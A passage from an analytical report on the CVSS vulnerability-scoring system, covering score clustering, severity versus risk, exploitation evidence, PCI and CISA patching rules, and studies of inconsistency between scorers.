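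The formula also can't reflect differences that its inputs are too coarse to record. Attack Complexity can only be Low or High, so a race condition that an attacker exploits after a few tries can get the same High rating as one that takes a week of trying.

### A formula that levels off

Each further High loss adds less to the impact sub-score, because it closes only 56 per cent of whatever gap remains between the sub-score and 1. With the easiest attack conditions, the base scores level off in the same way:

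| Impacts rated High (the rest None) | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Two | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Three | 9.8 | 10.0 |

With Scope Unchanged, total loss of a second property (confidentiality, integrity or availability) adds 1.6 points, and total loss of the third adds only 0.7. With Scope Changed, the third adds nothing because two total losses already give the maximum score of 10.

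The easiest attacks also have a high minimum score, because even the mildest possible impact, a single Low, scores 5.3. Flaws that are this easy to exploit and have Scope Unchanged can only score 5.3, 6.5, 7.3, 7.5, 8.2, 8.6, 9.1, 9.4 or 9.8, and they make up at least 29 per cent of the records in the 2021 count.

In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) view the formula more favourably, crediting its fifteenth-power term with keeping everything from scoring 10.0. The term does help a little. A remote attack that needs an ordinary account, crosses a security boundary and causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 9.9, and would score 10.0 without the term. The easiest attacks with the same impact are capped at 10.0 either way. Few flaws score exactly 10.0, but scores still bunch at other values. Hellsten and colleagues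 compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers struck in 2015. The version 3 scores in their sample had a median of 7.5, an upper quartile of 8.8 and a maximum of 9.8, all of which are among the five most common scores in the NVD.

A rough estimate from the vector counts suggests that most of the clustering would remain even if the formula gave each of the 2,592 strings its own score. The five most common scores would then belong to the five most common strings, which account for 39 per cent of the 2021 records. Under the real formula, the five most common scores account for at least 56 per cent. All 9,979 flaws counted at 9.8 have the same string, so no formula based on the eight answers could separate them. The new metrics and lookup table in version 4.0 are meant to spread scores out, but flaws with identical answers still get the same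 score.

### Flaws that look alike

Gueye and Mell compared the possible CVSS scores with the scores that vulnerabilities had received. If every version 3 vector string were equally likely, the scores would form a rough hump that peaked a little above the middle of the scale. Instead, the 55,441 version 3 scores that the NVD gave between 2015 and 2019 formed a few tall spikes. Most of the vulnerabilities were open to attack over a network, easy to exploit without privileges, and confined to one security boundary. The pattern hardly changed from year to year, and 118,173 version 2 scores going back to 2005 showed much the same pattern. Gueye and Mell concluded that a few types of vulnerability dominate, and that the community had not been good at eliminating the most common ones.

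But their evidence is analysts' answers, so it shows that analysts keep describing flaws in the same way. That could be because the flaws are alike, as they often are. On NIST's *NVD Dashboard* in June 2026, five of the twenty most recently scored flaws had a 7.8, and four of those were memory faults in the same versions of Acrobat Reader.

The scoring rules also push different flaws towards the same metric values. Reid and colleagues record that, during work on version 2, the SIG decided that an analyst who finds several ways to exploit a flaw should score each one and keep the highest score. Indirect gains count too, so a flaw that lets an attacker alter the operating system's password file counts as a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Both rules were meant to make analysts more consistent, but they also push doubtful cases towards the highest values, as does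 the version 3.1 instruction to assume a reasonable worst case. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a chapter of an online guide to risk-based prioritisation, reports that about 43 per cent of version 3 records have all three impacts rated High, and that four of the 27 impact combinations cover 83 per cent of records.

A good part of the crowding at the top comes from leaving one optional metric blank, the maturity of the available attack code, because CVSS treats a blank as the most severe answer. The same chapter uses data from a project that fills in this metric for the NVD's scores. With the metric filled in, the share of flaws rated High or Critical falls from about 55 to about 35 per cent, and a 9.8 can become 9.6, 9.3 or 9.0, depending on the state of the code.

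Habit may also play a part. According to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), the strings for flaws in the Linux kernel follow "a nearly fixed template", and outside databases usually assign them rather than the kernel's maintainers. An outsider with thousands of records to score has a strong incentive to reuse the last answer. Kernel flaws may also really be that similar, and counts of strings cannot distinguish the two explanations.

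### What a tie costs

Tied scores are a problem when each flaw needs separate work and there is time for only some of them. They do no harm when one update removes all the tied flaws, as it probably would for the four in Acrobat Reader.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues measured this bunching in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), using 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security updates between April and July 2024. Six flaws tied for the highest CVSS score, 9.8. The top 20 grew to 198 flaws when it included every flaw tied with the twentieth, so a team with time for 20 fixes would have to choose most of them by some other criterion. Grouping the scores into one-point bins did not help much, since more than half of the 600 flaws fell into the top three non-empty bins. SSVC, which recommends actions instead of giving scores, also produced large ties, with 279 flaws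 in its top 20 when the researchers assumed that every affected system was highly important.

Different kinds of flaws also get the same score. In the 2021 count, two strings account for the flaws at 7.8. One, with 4,378 records, describes an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine and needs no action from another user. The other, with 3,978, describes an attacker who has no account and needs a user to do something, such as open a malicious document. A company that filters its email attachments carefully has some protection against the second but none against the first. A flaw that exposes data, one that alters data and one that stops a service can all score 7.5, as can one that allows a complete takeover but needs both favourable conditions and a click from a user. On NIST's dashboard in June 2026, a flaw that let a malicious file server redirect a program's connections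 and one that let an authorised Windows user read information on the same machine both scored 6.5.

### CVSS as a compression algorithm

In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2019) called CVSS "just a buggy compression algorithm" that puts complex qualitative data on a number line. Aitel, who had used CVSS extensively in a consulting practice, was recommending the SEI's 2018 critique.

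Identifying one of the 2,592 possible strings takes up to 12 yes-or-no questions. Identifying one of the 101 possible scores takes up to seven, and one of the four severity bands takes two. The string already leaves out most of what the analyst knew about the flaw, and each step from string to score to band loses more information that can't be recovered from the result.

As Aitel concedes, losing information is not a fault in itself. A compressed photograph, for example, leaves out detail that the eye would hardly notice. But Aitel argues, following the SEI researchers, that there is no reason to think CVSS keeps the useful information. The NIST experiment three years later partly answers this objection, since it found that the scores largely kept the experts' order of severity. Still, someone who sees only the 7.8 can't tell whether an attacker needs an account or needs a user to click something,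 and some defenders need to know which in order to decide what to do.

FIRST's rule that publishers must include the vector string with the score is a good remedy for part of this problem. A reader who has the string can undo the last steps of the compression and sort the flaws scored 7.8 into the two groups. The rule doesn't help when a dashboard or contract includes only the number, or when another score uses the number as an input, as OWASP's score for AI agents does.

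### When a few bands are enough

Defenders of CVSS can reply that a severity scale does not have to separate every case. Hospitals sort emergency patients into a handful of categories and accept that many will share one. Sophos points out that more answer options would make scoring slower, and that CVSS is meant to be a quick guide. People can also distinguish only so many levels of severity. The experts in the NIST experiment put the 66 most common strings on 16 levels, while CVSS gives those strings at least 23 different scores. The formula therefore already draws more distinctions than its maintainers do, and a finer scale might only break ties at random.

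The reply works well where the reader needs a rough label. A software maker can use "Critical" to tell customers that a flaw is serious, even if many other flaws have the same rating. Bands also work for setting deadlines if the organisation has enough staff to fix everything in a band by the deadline.

Pass marks are more doubtful. The payment-card industry's standard requires companies to resolve any flaw scoring 4.0 or more that an external scan finds. Medium severity starts at 4.0, and more than 96 per cent of CVEs are Medium or above, according to the guide to risk-based prioritisation, so the standard comes close to requiring companies to fix everything. That may be a sensible policy for internet-facing machines, but the score has very little effect on which flaws they must fix.

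The reply fails when an organisation has more vulnerabilities than it has time to fix, which is the usual situation. Sophos cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If its vulnerabilities were divided among the bands like those published in November 2026, it could fix all the Critical ones, which make up 9 per cent of the total, and about one in seven of the High ones. It could not use the band to choose among the High ones, and most scores within the band fall on the same few values. Koscinski and colleagues advise organisations to break such ties with their own criteria, such as how much the business depends on the affected machine.

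## Severity mistaken for risk

An organisation's own criteria matter even when flaws have different CVSS scores, because base scores measure severity rather than risk. Severity in CVSS combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how bad the consequences would be. Risk combines the probability of harm with its size, for a particular organisation or population. A flaw therefore has one base score, but its risk differs for each organisation running the software.

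The server flaw from the worked example, which lets a stranger on the internet take over a machine with one message, has a base score of 9.8 wherever the program runs. Suppose a hospital runs the program on the internet-facing machine that handles its appointments, and an engineering firm runs the same version on a test machine in a laboratory whose network has no outside connection. The hospital's records server has a different flaw, which scores 7.5 because it only exposes data, but criminals are already using it. The probabilities and costs below are invented.

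| | Hospital, appointments | Hospital, records | Engineering firm, test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Chance of a break-in through the flaw this year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a break-in | $2 million | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Chance × cost | $100,000 | $200,000 | $5 |

The same 9.8 goes with risks that differ by a factor of 20,000, and the hospital should probably fix its 7.5 first. (Multiplying chance by cost is only one way to combine them. A hospital that could not survive a $2 million loss might reasonably give it extra weight.)

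The firm can use the environmental metrics to lower its score. If its staff change Attack Vector to Adjacent, because an attacker would have to be on the laboratory's own network, and rate their need for confidentiality, integrity and availability as Low, the score falls from 9.8 to 6.9. This correction is sensible, but none of these metrics measures how likely anyone is to attack the firm.

### Patching the highest scores first

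Many organisations still fix vulnerabilities in order of CVSS score, starting with the 10s. They reason that the score measures the consequences of an attack, that attackers exploit high-scoring flaws more often than low-scoring ones, and that local circumstances can be ignored because they rarely change the order.

The score only partly measures consequences, because it also reflects how easy the attack is. For example, a complete takeover that is very hard to achieve scores 6.0, while an easy attack that only steals data scores 7.5. The impact metrics also record what happens to a computer system, so stealing a hospital's patient files and stealing a chess club's membership list can both count as a High loss of confidentiality.

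No base metric measures how many machines are affected, either. POODLE, a weakness in an old encryption protocol disclosed in 2014, has a version 3 score of 3.4 (Low). Howland objects to this score because POODLE affected almost a million websites, according to Sophos. The score may have been fair for any one of those websites, but a government or a large hosting company has to consider the total harm, which a score for a single case doesn't measure.

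The example of the hospital and the firm shows how much local circumstances can matter. People ignore them mainly because adjusting scores takes work. In the TechTarget interview, Manion said CERT/CC filled in all three groups of metrics in its own notices, and readers could see the score drop as it did. He expected that doing the same for a large set of flaws would leave far fewer rated High or Critical. But an organisation with thousands of machines and tens of thousands of open flaws can't do this by hand, so a crude ranking that its staff can follow may be better.

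### What attackers exploit

In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento tested whether CVSS scores predict attacks. In a case-control study, they compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar unexploited flaws and checked whether high scores were more common in the first group. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Sophos, that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is "equivalent to randomly picking vulnerabilities to fix". Published attack code predicted attacks better, and an exploit on the criminal market was a better predictor still. The study predates CVSS version 3, so its result applies to version 2 scores.

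Howland's 2023 analysis covered more than 28,000 flaws with version 3 scores. Flaws scoring 7 were the most likely to have working exploits. Those scoring 5 were more likely to have them than those scoring 6, and those scoring 10 were less likely than those scoring 8 or 9. An exploit may never be used on a victim, so these figures measure whether exploits exist more than whether attackers use them. Sophos suggests several reasons why attackers might not follow the scores, including how many people use a product and what a particular criminal group wants.

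Patching by score still has some value despite these findings, but a moderate difference in severity cannot make up for the enormous differences in how likely flaws are to be attacked. Attackers use some flaws within days and never touch most of the rest. If they chose at random, every flaw would have the same chance of attack, and defenders would do well to fix the most damaging ones first.

By most estimates, attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. Sophos put the share at 2 to 5 per cent in an article from about 2024. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's more recent figure of about 1.4 per cent has held steady as the number of CVEs has grown. All such figures leave out attacks that nobody has noticed.

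The number of exploited flaws also depends heavily on the definition used. Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that came to light and were under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, shows 674 new listings for the same eight months. It dates each flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, so the total can include older flaws. The site also warns against dividing its listings by the number of new CVEs. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in what attackers do.

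Even a rough estimate of the share of flaws that attackers exploit is enough to show a limit on how useful the severity bands can be. In November 2026, 51 per cent of newly scored flaws were High or Critical. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of all flaws, and all of those are High or Critical, about 97 of every 100 flaws in those two bands would still go unexploited. If all the exploited flaws were Critical, 84 of every 100 Critical flaws would still go unexploited.

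More recent evidence suggests that the answers behind the score carry some information about attacks. The security company Tenable calculates that 83 per cent of actively exploited flaws give the attacker total control of a system. Among version 3 records in general, about 43 per cent have all three impacts rated High. If those two descriptions mean roughly the same thing, flaws that give total control are about six times as likely to be exploited as the others. This is a rough estimate from figures with different definitions, one of them from a company that sells patching tools. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a flaw's impact is irrelevant to attackers.

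Flaws under heavy attack also tend to have high scores. Zero Day Clock publishes data from honeypots, decoy machines that record attempts to break in. Of seven flaws it labelled for the first week of September 2026, five scored 9.8, one 9.3 and one 6.1. But honeypots mostly record automated attacks over the internet, and flaws that allow such attacks get high exploitability values. A flaw that an intruder uses after getting inside a company's network would seldom appear in this data.

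A high CVSS score is a weak sign that attackers will use a flaw, and a low one does not rule it out. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, who helped create CVSS, told CyberScoop that if you are interested in actual exploitation, you "can't use CVSS to help you figure that out". After CVSS, he helped develop EPSS to predict exploitation.

### Payment-card scans

Companies that handle payment cards must show passing scans of their systems at least once every three months. A scan from outside the company's network fails if it finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the industry's rules, also fails scans automatically for faults such as default passwords. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, explains that companies must deal with flaws scoring 4.0 or higher "regardless of what the organization thinks of their risk".

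Software applies the threshold. Qualys' scanning service, according to its *PCI Pass/Fail Criteria*, uses the version 3.1 base score from NIST, then version 3.0 if there is none, and then version 2. The calculation does not account for whether the scanned company's own defences would stop the attack.

The rules are much more flexible inside the network. The PCI Security Standards Council lets a company rank flaws itself, adjusting outside ratings to its own circumstances. The company must install patches for the flaws it ranks critical within a month of their release, and it sets its own deadlines for the rest. Tevora, another consultancy, confirms that version 4.0.1 of the standard makes CVSS required for external scans and optional for internal ones.

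The council has a reason for treating the two differently. *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a set of slides by Young, notes that internet-facing addresses carry more risk. The external rule therefore accounts for one local fact, internet exposure, and ignores the others. It also spares the card industry from judging thousands of companies' arguments that a particular flaw does not matter to them. A company that would rather not spend money on patching has a motive to make such arguments.

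### US federal deadlines

In 2015 the US government gave its civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets compulsory security rules for those agencies, replaced that order with *BOD 19-02*. The new order gave agencies 15 days to fix a Critical flaw and 30 days to fix a High one, counting from the day a scan first found it. CISA took the ratings from the NVD's CVSS scores where it could.

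Changing a single metric could therefore double a deadline, as requiring a click would for the server flaw. This directive set no deadline for a flaw scoring 6.9, even if criminals were using it.

CISA filled that gap in November 2021 with a second directive, based on its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE was older. The score-based deadlines also remained in force. In guidance added to the 2019 directive, CISA called base scores alone "insufficient to drive prioritization". It encouraged agencies to check the catalogue first and apply environmental metrics where they could, and acknowledged that it could not know each agency's circumstances.

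On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced both directives with BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines from four facts: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give total or only partial control. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. CISA also ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

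The four facts give 16 combinations. These examples come from Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

| Publicly exposed | Known to be exploited | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

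CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each CVE. This is a practical way to reduce the work of local adjustment, because an agency only has to determine whether its own machine is exposed. Jonathan Spring, one of the SEI critics and now a senior technical adviser at CISA, was one of the officials who explained the directive in a CISA blog post.

The directive comes closer to measuring risk than a base score does. Exploitation, automation and exposure affect the chance of an attack, and control affects the damage. But the directive ignores what the machine is used for, so a public server that handles benefit payments and one that displays a canteen menu could have the same deadline. Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs the patching company Averlon, told Mascellino that knowing a flaw is under attack is only half the job, and the other half is "whether it matters in your environment".

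It is also unclear whether agencies can meet the deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, at one large agency CISA studied, 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell in the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Tenable similarly advises agencies to plan to check for intruders routinely, since most exploited flaws give total control. These views are compatible with CISA's figure, because 1 per cent of a large agency's open flaws can still affect many machines.

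Organisations in general have been getting slower at fixing flaws. According to Verizon figures cited by CISA, they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days to do so. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the new deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". It adds that the guidance does not cover flaws under attack that are not yet in the catalogue, or flaws with no patch.

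Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, sets the same date for the companies that sell them. It had planned to give these companies until June 2027, but brought the date forward because of the directive. Companies that miss the December date must comply under a corrective plan by 7 March 2027 or lose their certification.

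### What FIRST intended

FIRST responds to the criticism that CVSS is a poor guide to risk by saying that the base score was never meant to be one. Its current documents support this. The version 4.0 specification defines the purpose of CVSS as communicating the characteristics and severity of flaws, and Sophos counts 41 uses of "severity" in it and three of "risk".

The older documents give less support to FIRST's position that CVSS measures severity rather than risk. In the version 2 specification, "risk" appears 21 times and "severity" three times. The specification presented CVSS as a way to help managers find and fix the flaws that "pose the greatest risk". Organisations that built rules on scores in those years were using CVSS for something close to its stated purpose, and some of those rules stayed in place after the wording changed.

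Manion accepts that the documents are now clear. In the TechTarget interview, he objects to how readers use the base scores that vendors and the NVD publish, which he calls "free base score candy". Each reader is meant to add information about current threats and local conditions, but most "take the base score, stop thinking about it, and run with that", and some guidance and rules encourage this. Because the adjustments usually lower the score, a reader who skips them will usually overestimate the danger.

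Manion's argument is hard to answer by pointing to the specification, because a person who sees 9.8 on a dashboard has probably not read it, and a payment-card scanner that compares a base score with 4.0 gives no one a chance to add local information. FIRST is not responsible for every misuse of a free standard, but a design that depends on work most users skip has a practical fault, even if its documentation is correct and every weight in the formula is perfect.

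### CVSS as a shared language

Many practitioners want to keep CVSS anyway. Romanosky told CyberScoop that the original aim was to list systematically the ways a flaw can be exploited and the possible consequences. He accepts that turning such descriptions into a number is always imperfect, but says he has seen nobody come up with anything better. He also points out that governments and companies around the world already use CVSS.

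Even Manion, who wants to replace CVSS, thinks its shared vocabulary helps when a vendor and a researcher disagree about whether an attack can come over a network, because it gives them something concrete to settle. It also lets a customer with products from 50 software makers compare their notices without learning 50 separate scales. These benefits come mostly from the shared questions and the vector string. The numeric score adds a quick summary, which is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to look further.

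Pete Allor of Red Hat blames much of the problem on how CVSS scores are assigned and used. He said the NVD had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, so they worked with limited knowledge and assumed the worst to be safe. Auditors and regulators then treated the scores as authoritative and told companies to fix everything above a certain level. Allor said "it's not that CVSS is bad," but that people have "blind faith" in one score for every situation.

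Jerry Gamblin of Cisco recommends using CVSS as one tool among many, and says he has never seen a successful patching programme that leaves out the base score. This is limited evidence that the score helps, because nearly every programme uses it, including the unsuccessful ones. Federal agencies will now provide a better test, since they may leave the score out.

The defenders and critics of CVSS disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither Romanosky nor Gamblin claims that a base score alone should decide what to fix first, and Manion accepts organisations using it as one input. The shared-language argument is a good reason to keep publishing scores and vector strings, but it does not support a rule that converts a score directly into a deadline.

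### A queue of 100,000 flaws

The growing number of CVEs makes a queue based on scores harder to manage. FIRST had forecast about 66,000 for 2026, and the count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

No single AI project accounts for much of this growth. Cornelißen reports that by 9 November VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic. That was about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and the rest of the AI-assisted finds came from many other researchers and companies.

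If about half of the year's roughly 100,000 CVEs are High or Critical, as in November, those two bands contain around 50,000 flaws, more than the 2025 total across all severities. No organisation runs all the affected software, but each organisation's list of flaws will tend to grow with the total.

Suppose a team had just enough time in 2025 to fix every High and Critical flaw in its software, which made up about half the list. If the number of flaws doubles while the mix of severities and the size of the team stay the same, the team can fix only about a quarter of the list. If it fixed the most severe flaws first, it would fix all the Critical ones and about two in five of the High ones. The High flaws it left open would probably include some that attackers were using.

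If VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent holds, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 670 among the 2025 CVEs to 1,400 among the 2026 CVEs. A large organisation could still check each of those 1,400 against the software it runs, but it could not do that for 50,000.

Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attacks on flaws that vendors had already disclosed and patched. Greig reports that they think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch and build an exploit from what changed. The base score doesn't change when such attacks begin, so a flaw scored 6.5 stays behind thousands of others in the queue. Under BOD 26-04, by contrast, the deadline for fixing it becomes shorter as soon as CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue.

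## Whether different scorers reach the same score

The order of a patching queue also depends on who answered the eight questions about each flaw. If one analyst would give a flaw 7.2 and another 9.1, the choice of analyst can change its place in the queue. FIRST wants the scorer to make no difference, and its version 3.1 specification calls scoring "agnostic to the individual and their organization".

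Scoring is consistent if different people give a flaw the same score and one person gives it the same score on different days. It is valid if it measures what it should, which for CVSS is severity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but not valid. Inconsistency limits validity, because when two analysts give the same flaw different scores, at most one of them can be right.

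NIST's experiment gave twelve judges finished vector strings, so it could not show whether two people would write the same string for the same flaw.

### A survey of 196 CVSS users

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues studied whether different scorers reach the same score. They first asked three experienced scorers, and then 18 more, where disagreements usually arise. They used the answers to choose which metrics to test, and settled on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. The other five metrics depend more on how customers set up the software, which a short description can't convey.

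In the winter of 2020–21 they surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each person scored four security problems, assigned at random from two sets. Most were of very common types:

- Flaws in Google Chrome and Adobe Acrobat let a malicious PDF write outside the memory set aside for it and run the attacker's code.
- Some Android banking apps did not check that they were talking to the real server, so an attacker in between could intercept the traffic.
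- Cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim must click a specially made link. In the stored kind, the attacker leaves the script on the site, and it runs for anyone who opens the page.
- An SQL injection flaw in a Cisco product let someone with an administrator's login send unauthorised commands to its database.

The researchers treated FIRST's scoring examples as the correct answers. The scores below come from each flaw's published vector string, with only the disputed answer changed.

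| Flaw | Metric | FIRST's answer | Share who gave it | Score with FIRST's answer | Score with the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | about 70% | 8.8 High | 7.8 High (Local) |
| Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | about 60% | 7.8 High | 8.8 High (Network) |
| Banking apps | Attack Vector | Network | about 60% | 7.4 High | 6.8 Medium (Adjacent) |
| Reflected XSS | User Interaction | Required | 76% | 6.1 Medium | 7.2 High (None) |
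| Stored XSS | User Interaction | Required | 58% | 5.4 Medium | 6.4 Medium (None) |
| Reflected XSS | Scope | Changed | about 40% | 6.1 Medium | 5.4 Medium (Unchanged) |
| SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 7.2 High | 9.1 Critical (Changed) |
| Chrome | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% | 8.8 High | 9.6 Critical (Changed) |

Four of these eight disputes move the flaw into a different severity band.

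Scorers who disagreed often both had sensible arguments. For example, a malicious PDF arrives over the network but does its damage on the victim's machine. A stored XSS attack doesn't require tricking the victim into clicking anything, but FIRST counts opening the page as user interaction.

The answers on Scope are the most worrying. For each of the five flaws the researchers used to test this metric, about 60 per cent of respondents chose Unchanged and 40 per cent chose Changed, whichever answer was correct. The answers therefore depended on the respondent and hardly at all on the flaw. One respondent made a similar point: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." With a 60–40 split, two people picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both toss a coin.

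Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answering. It is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. For Scope it never exceeded 0.08. For Attack Vector it was 0.33 on the Chrome flaw and 0.75 on the banking apps, although the scorers split in similar proportions on both. The Chrome split was between Network and Local, which the coefficient counts as two steps apart because it treats the possible answers as equally spaced. The banking split was between Network and Adjacent, which it counts as one step apart. In the CVSS formula, however, the two differences are closer in size, with a drop of 0.30 from Network to Local and 0.23 from Network to Adjacent. The 0.75 therefore overstates how close the scorers' CVSS scores would be.

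### How one answer changes the band

The SQL injection flaw shows how much a single answer can matter. Its published answers describe an easy attack over a network that needs an administrator's login but no click, and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With Scope Unchanged, the version 3.1 formula gives

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.235

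Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The sum is 7.108, which rounds up to 7.2 (High).

Now suppose the analyst chooses Changed, perhaps because the database seems separate from the web page in front of it. The value for High privileges rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and the other Impact formula applies:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 2.286

Impact = 7.52 × 0.8858 − 3.25 × 0.8948^15 = 6.048

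Base score = Roundup(1.08 × 8.334) = Roundup(9.001) = 9.1

The flaw is now rated Critical. More than half of the increase in its score comes from the new value for privileges, although the analyst's answer about privileges stayed the same.

### The same people nine months later

In autumn 2021, 59 participants from the main survey scored four flaws in a follow-up survey. They had scored two of the flaws before, and the other two were new to them. When rescoring the repeated flaws, 68 per cent of these participants changed the severity band.

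That figure includes everyone who changed the band of at least one of their two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so participants had not become generally stricter or more lenient.

The follow-up used the more disputed flaw from each of the XSS and PDF pairs, plus two missing precautions, which CVSS handles badly, so the rate for ordinary flaws is probably lower than 43 per cent. A small change in score can also move a flaw into a different band. Even so, people who disagree with their own earlier ratings this often can't be expected to agree closely with each other.

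### Why scorers disagree

Wunder and colleagues mainly blame the metrics and their documentation for inconsistent scores. Neither years of experience with CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of the documents made a detectable difference to how many answers respondents got right. Respondents did better if they consulted FIRST's documents while scoring, or if they correctly answered seven test questions about its rules. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because haste, chance or unmeasured traits could also account for the rest. However, an earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, found that experience improved accuracy.

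Only about a quarter of respondents used the CVSS documentation while scoring, and about 30 per cent had never opened it, whereas 77 per cent used an online calculator. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 57 per cent included the availability of data. FIRST's definition covers only the availability of the service, which 38 per cent knew.

The rules do not always make clear which value to choose. In its examples, FIRST classes the Acrobat flaw as Local but also recommends Network where a victim could load the file from either the network or local media. The guidance is spread over three documents.

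Some of the survey's items may not belong in CVSS, such as a server that revealed its software version and a router that lacked a setting to protect cookies. Neither problem does damage by itself, and under FIRST's rules a problem that does no damage has a severity of None. Only 9.2 per cent of respondents gave the server that rating, and 7.1 per cent gave it to the router. The NVD had scored them 5.3 and 6.1. One respondent who thought such a score was too high chose Physical as the Attack Vector just to get a Low result. Choosing metric values to reach a desired score produces a vector string that no longer describes the flaw.

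The researchers recommend that FIRST gather its guidance on hard cases in one place, build more of it into the calculator, and define Attack Vector and User Interaction more precisely. They also want FIRST to rethink Scope thoroughly and state whether missing precautions should get a score. These changes should make scoring more consistent but not necessarily more valid, because scorers can all follow a clear rule that misjudges severity.

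Most respondents already knew that scores vary from person to person, and most still found CVSS useful. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

### A test on randomly chosen flaws

The survey probably overstates disagreement in everyday scoring, because the researchers picked metrics that people argue about and gave respondents only a short description of each flaw. Respondents said that about ten people typically take part in an assessment at work, and 55 per cent said that colleagues always or often review their scores.

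The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) avoids the first problem by using a random sample. Three of the office's cybersecurity specialists divided up 72 vulnerabilities so that two specialists scored each one under version 3.1. They analysed 69 of these, and the two specialists' vector strings were identical for only eight, or 12 per cent. They found a similar level of inconsistency when they extended the test to an AI model.

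An agreement rate of 12 per cent sounds worse than it is, because one different answer out of eight counts as a failure. Two scorers who agreed on each metric 77 per cent of the time, independently of the other metrics, would produce identical strings about 12 per cent of the time. Different strings can also give the same score, so agreement on scores was probably higher. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score. It argued that the result shows why one trained team should score everyone's flaws. The argument is reasonable, but the inspectors did not test NIST's analysts, so we don't know how consistent those analysts are.

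### Several scores for one flaw

A flaw can have several published scores. The numbering authority and the NVD publish them, as do companies that distribute other people's software, such as Red Hat. CISA has also scored flaws since May 2024 through a programme called Vulnrichment. The inspectors counted at least 21,000 cases up to December 2025 in which NIST and CISA did the same task on the same record, even though both used the same contractor.

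A maker knows its own code and may have unpublished details, while NVD analysts work from the references in the CVE record and other public information, according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*. The maker also has a motive to score low, as AI developers do when they rate jailbreaks of their own models. NIST officials told the inspectors that submitters' scores may be biased, but gave no evidence.

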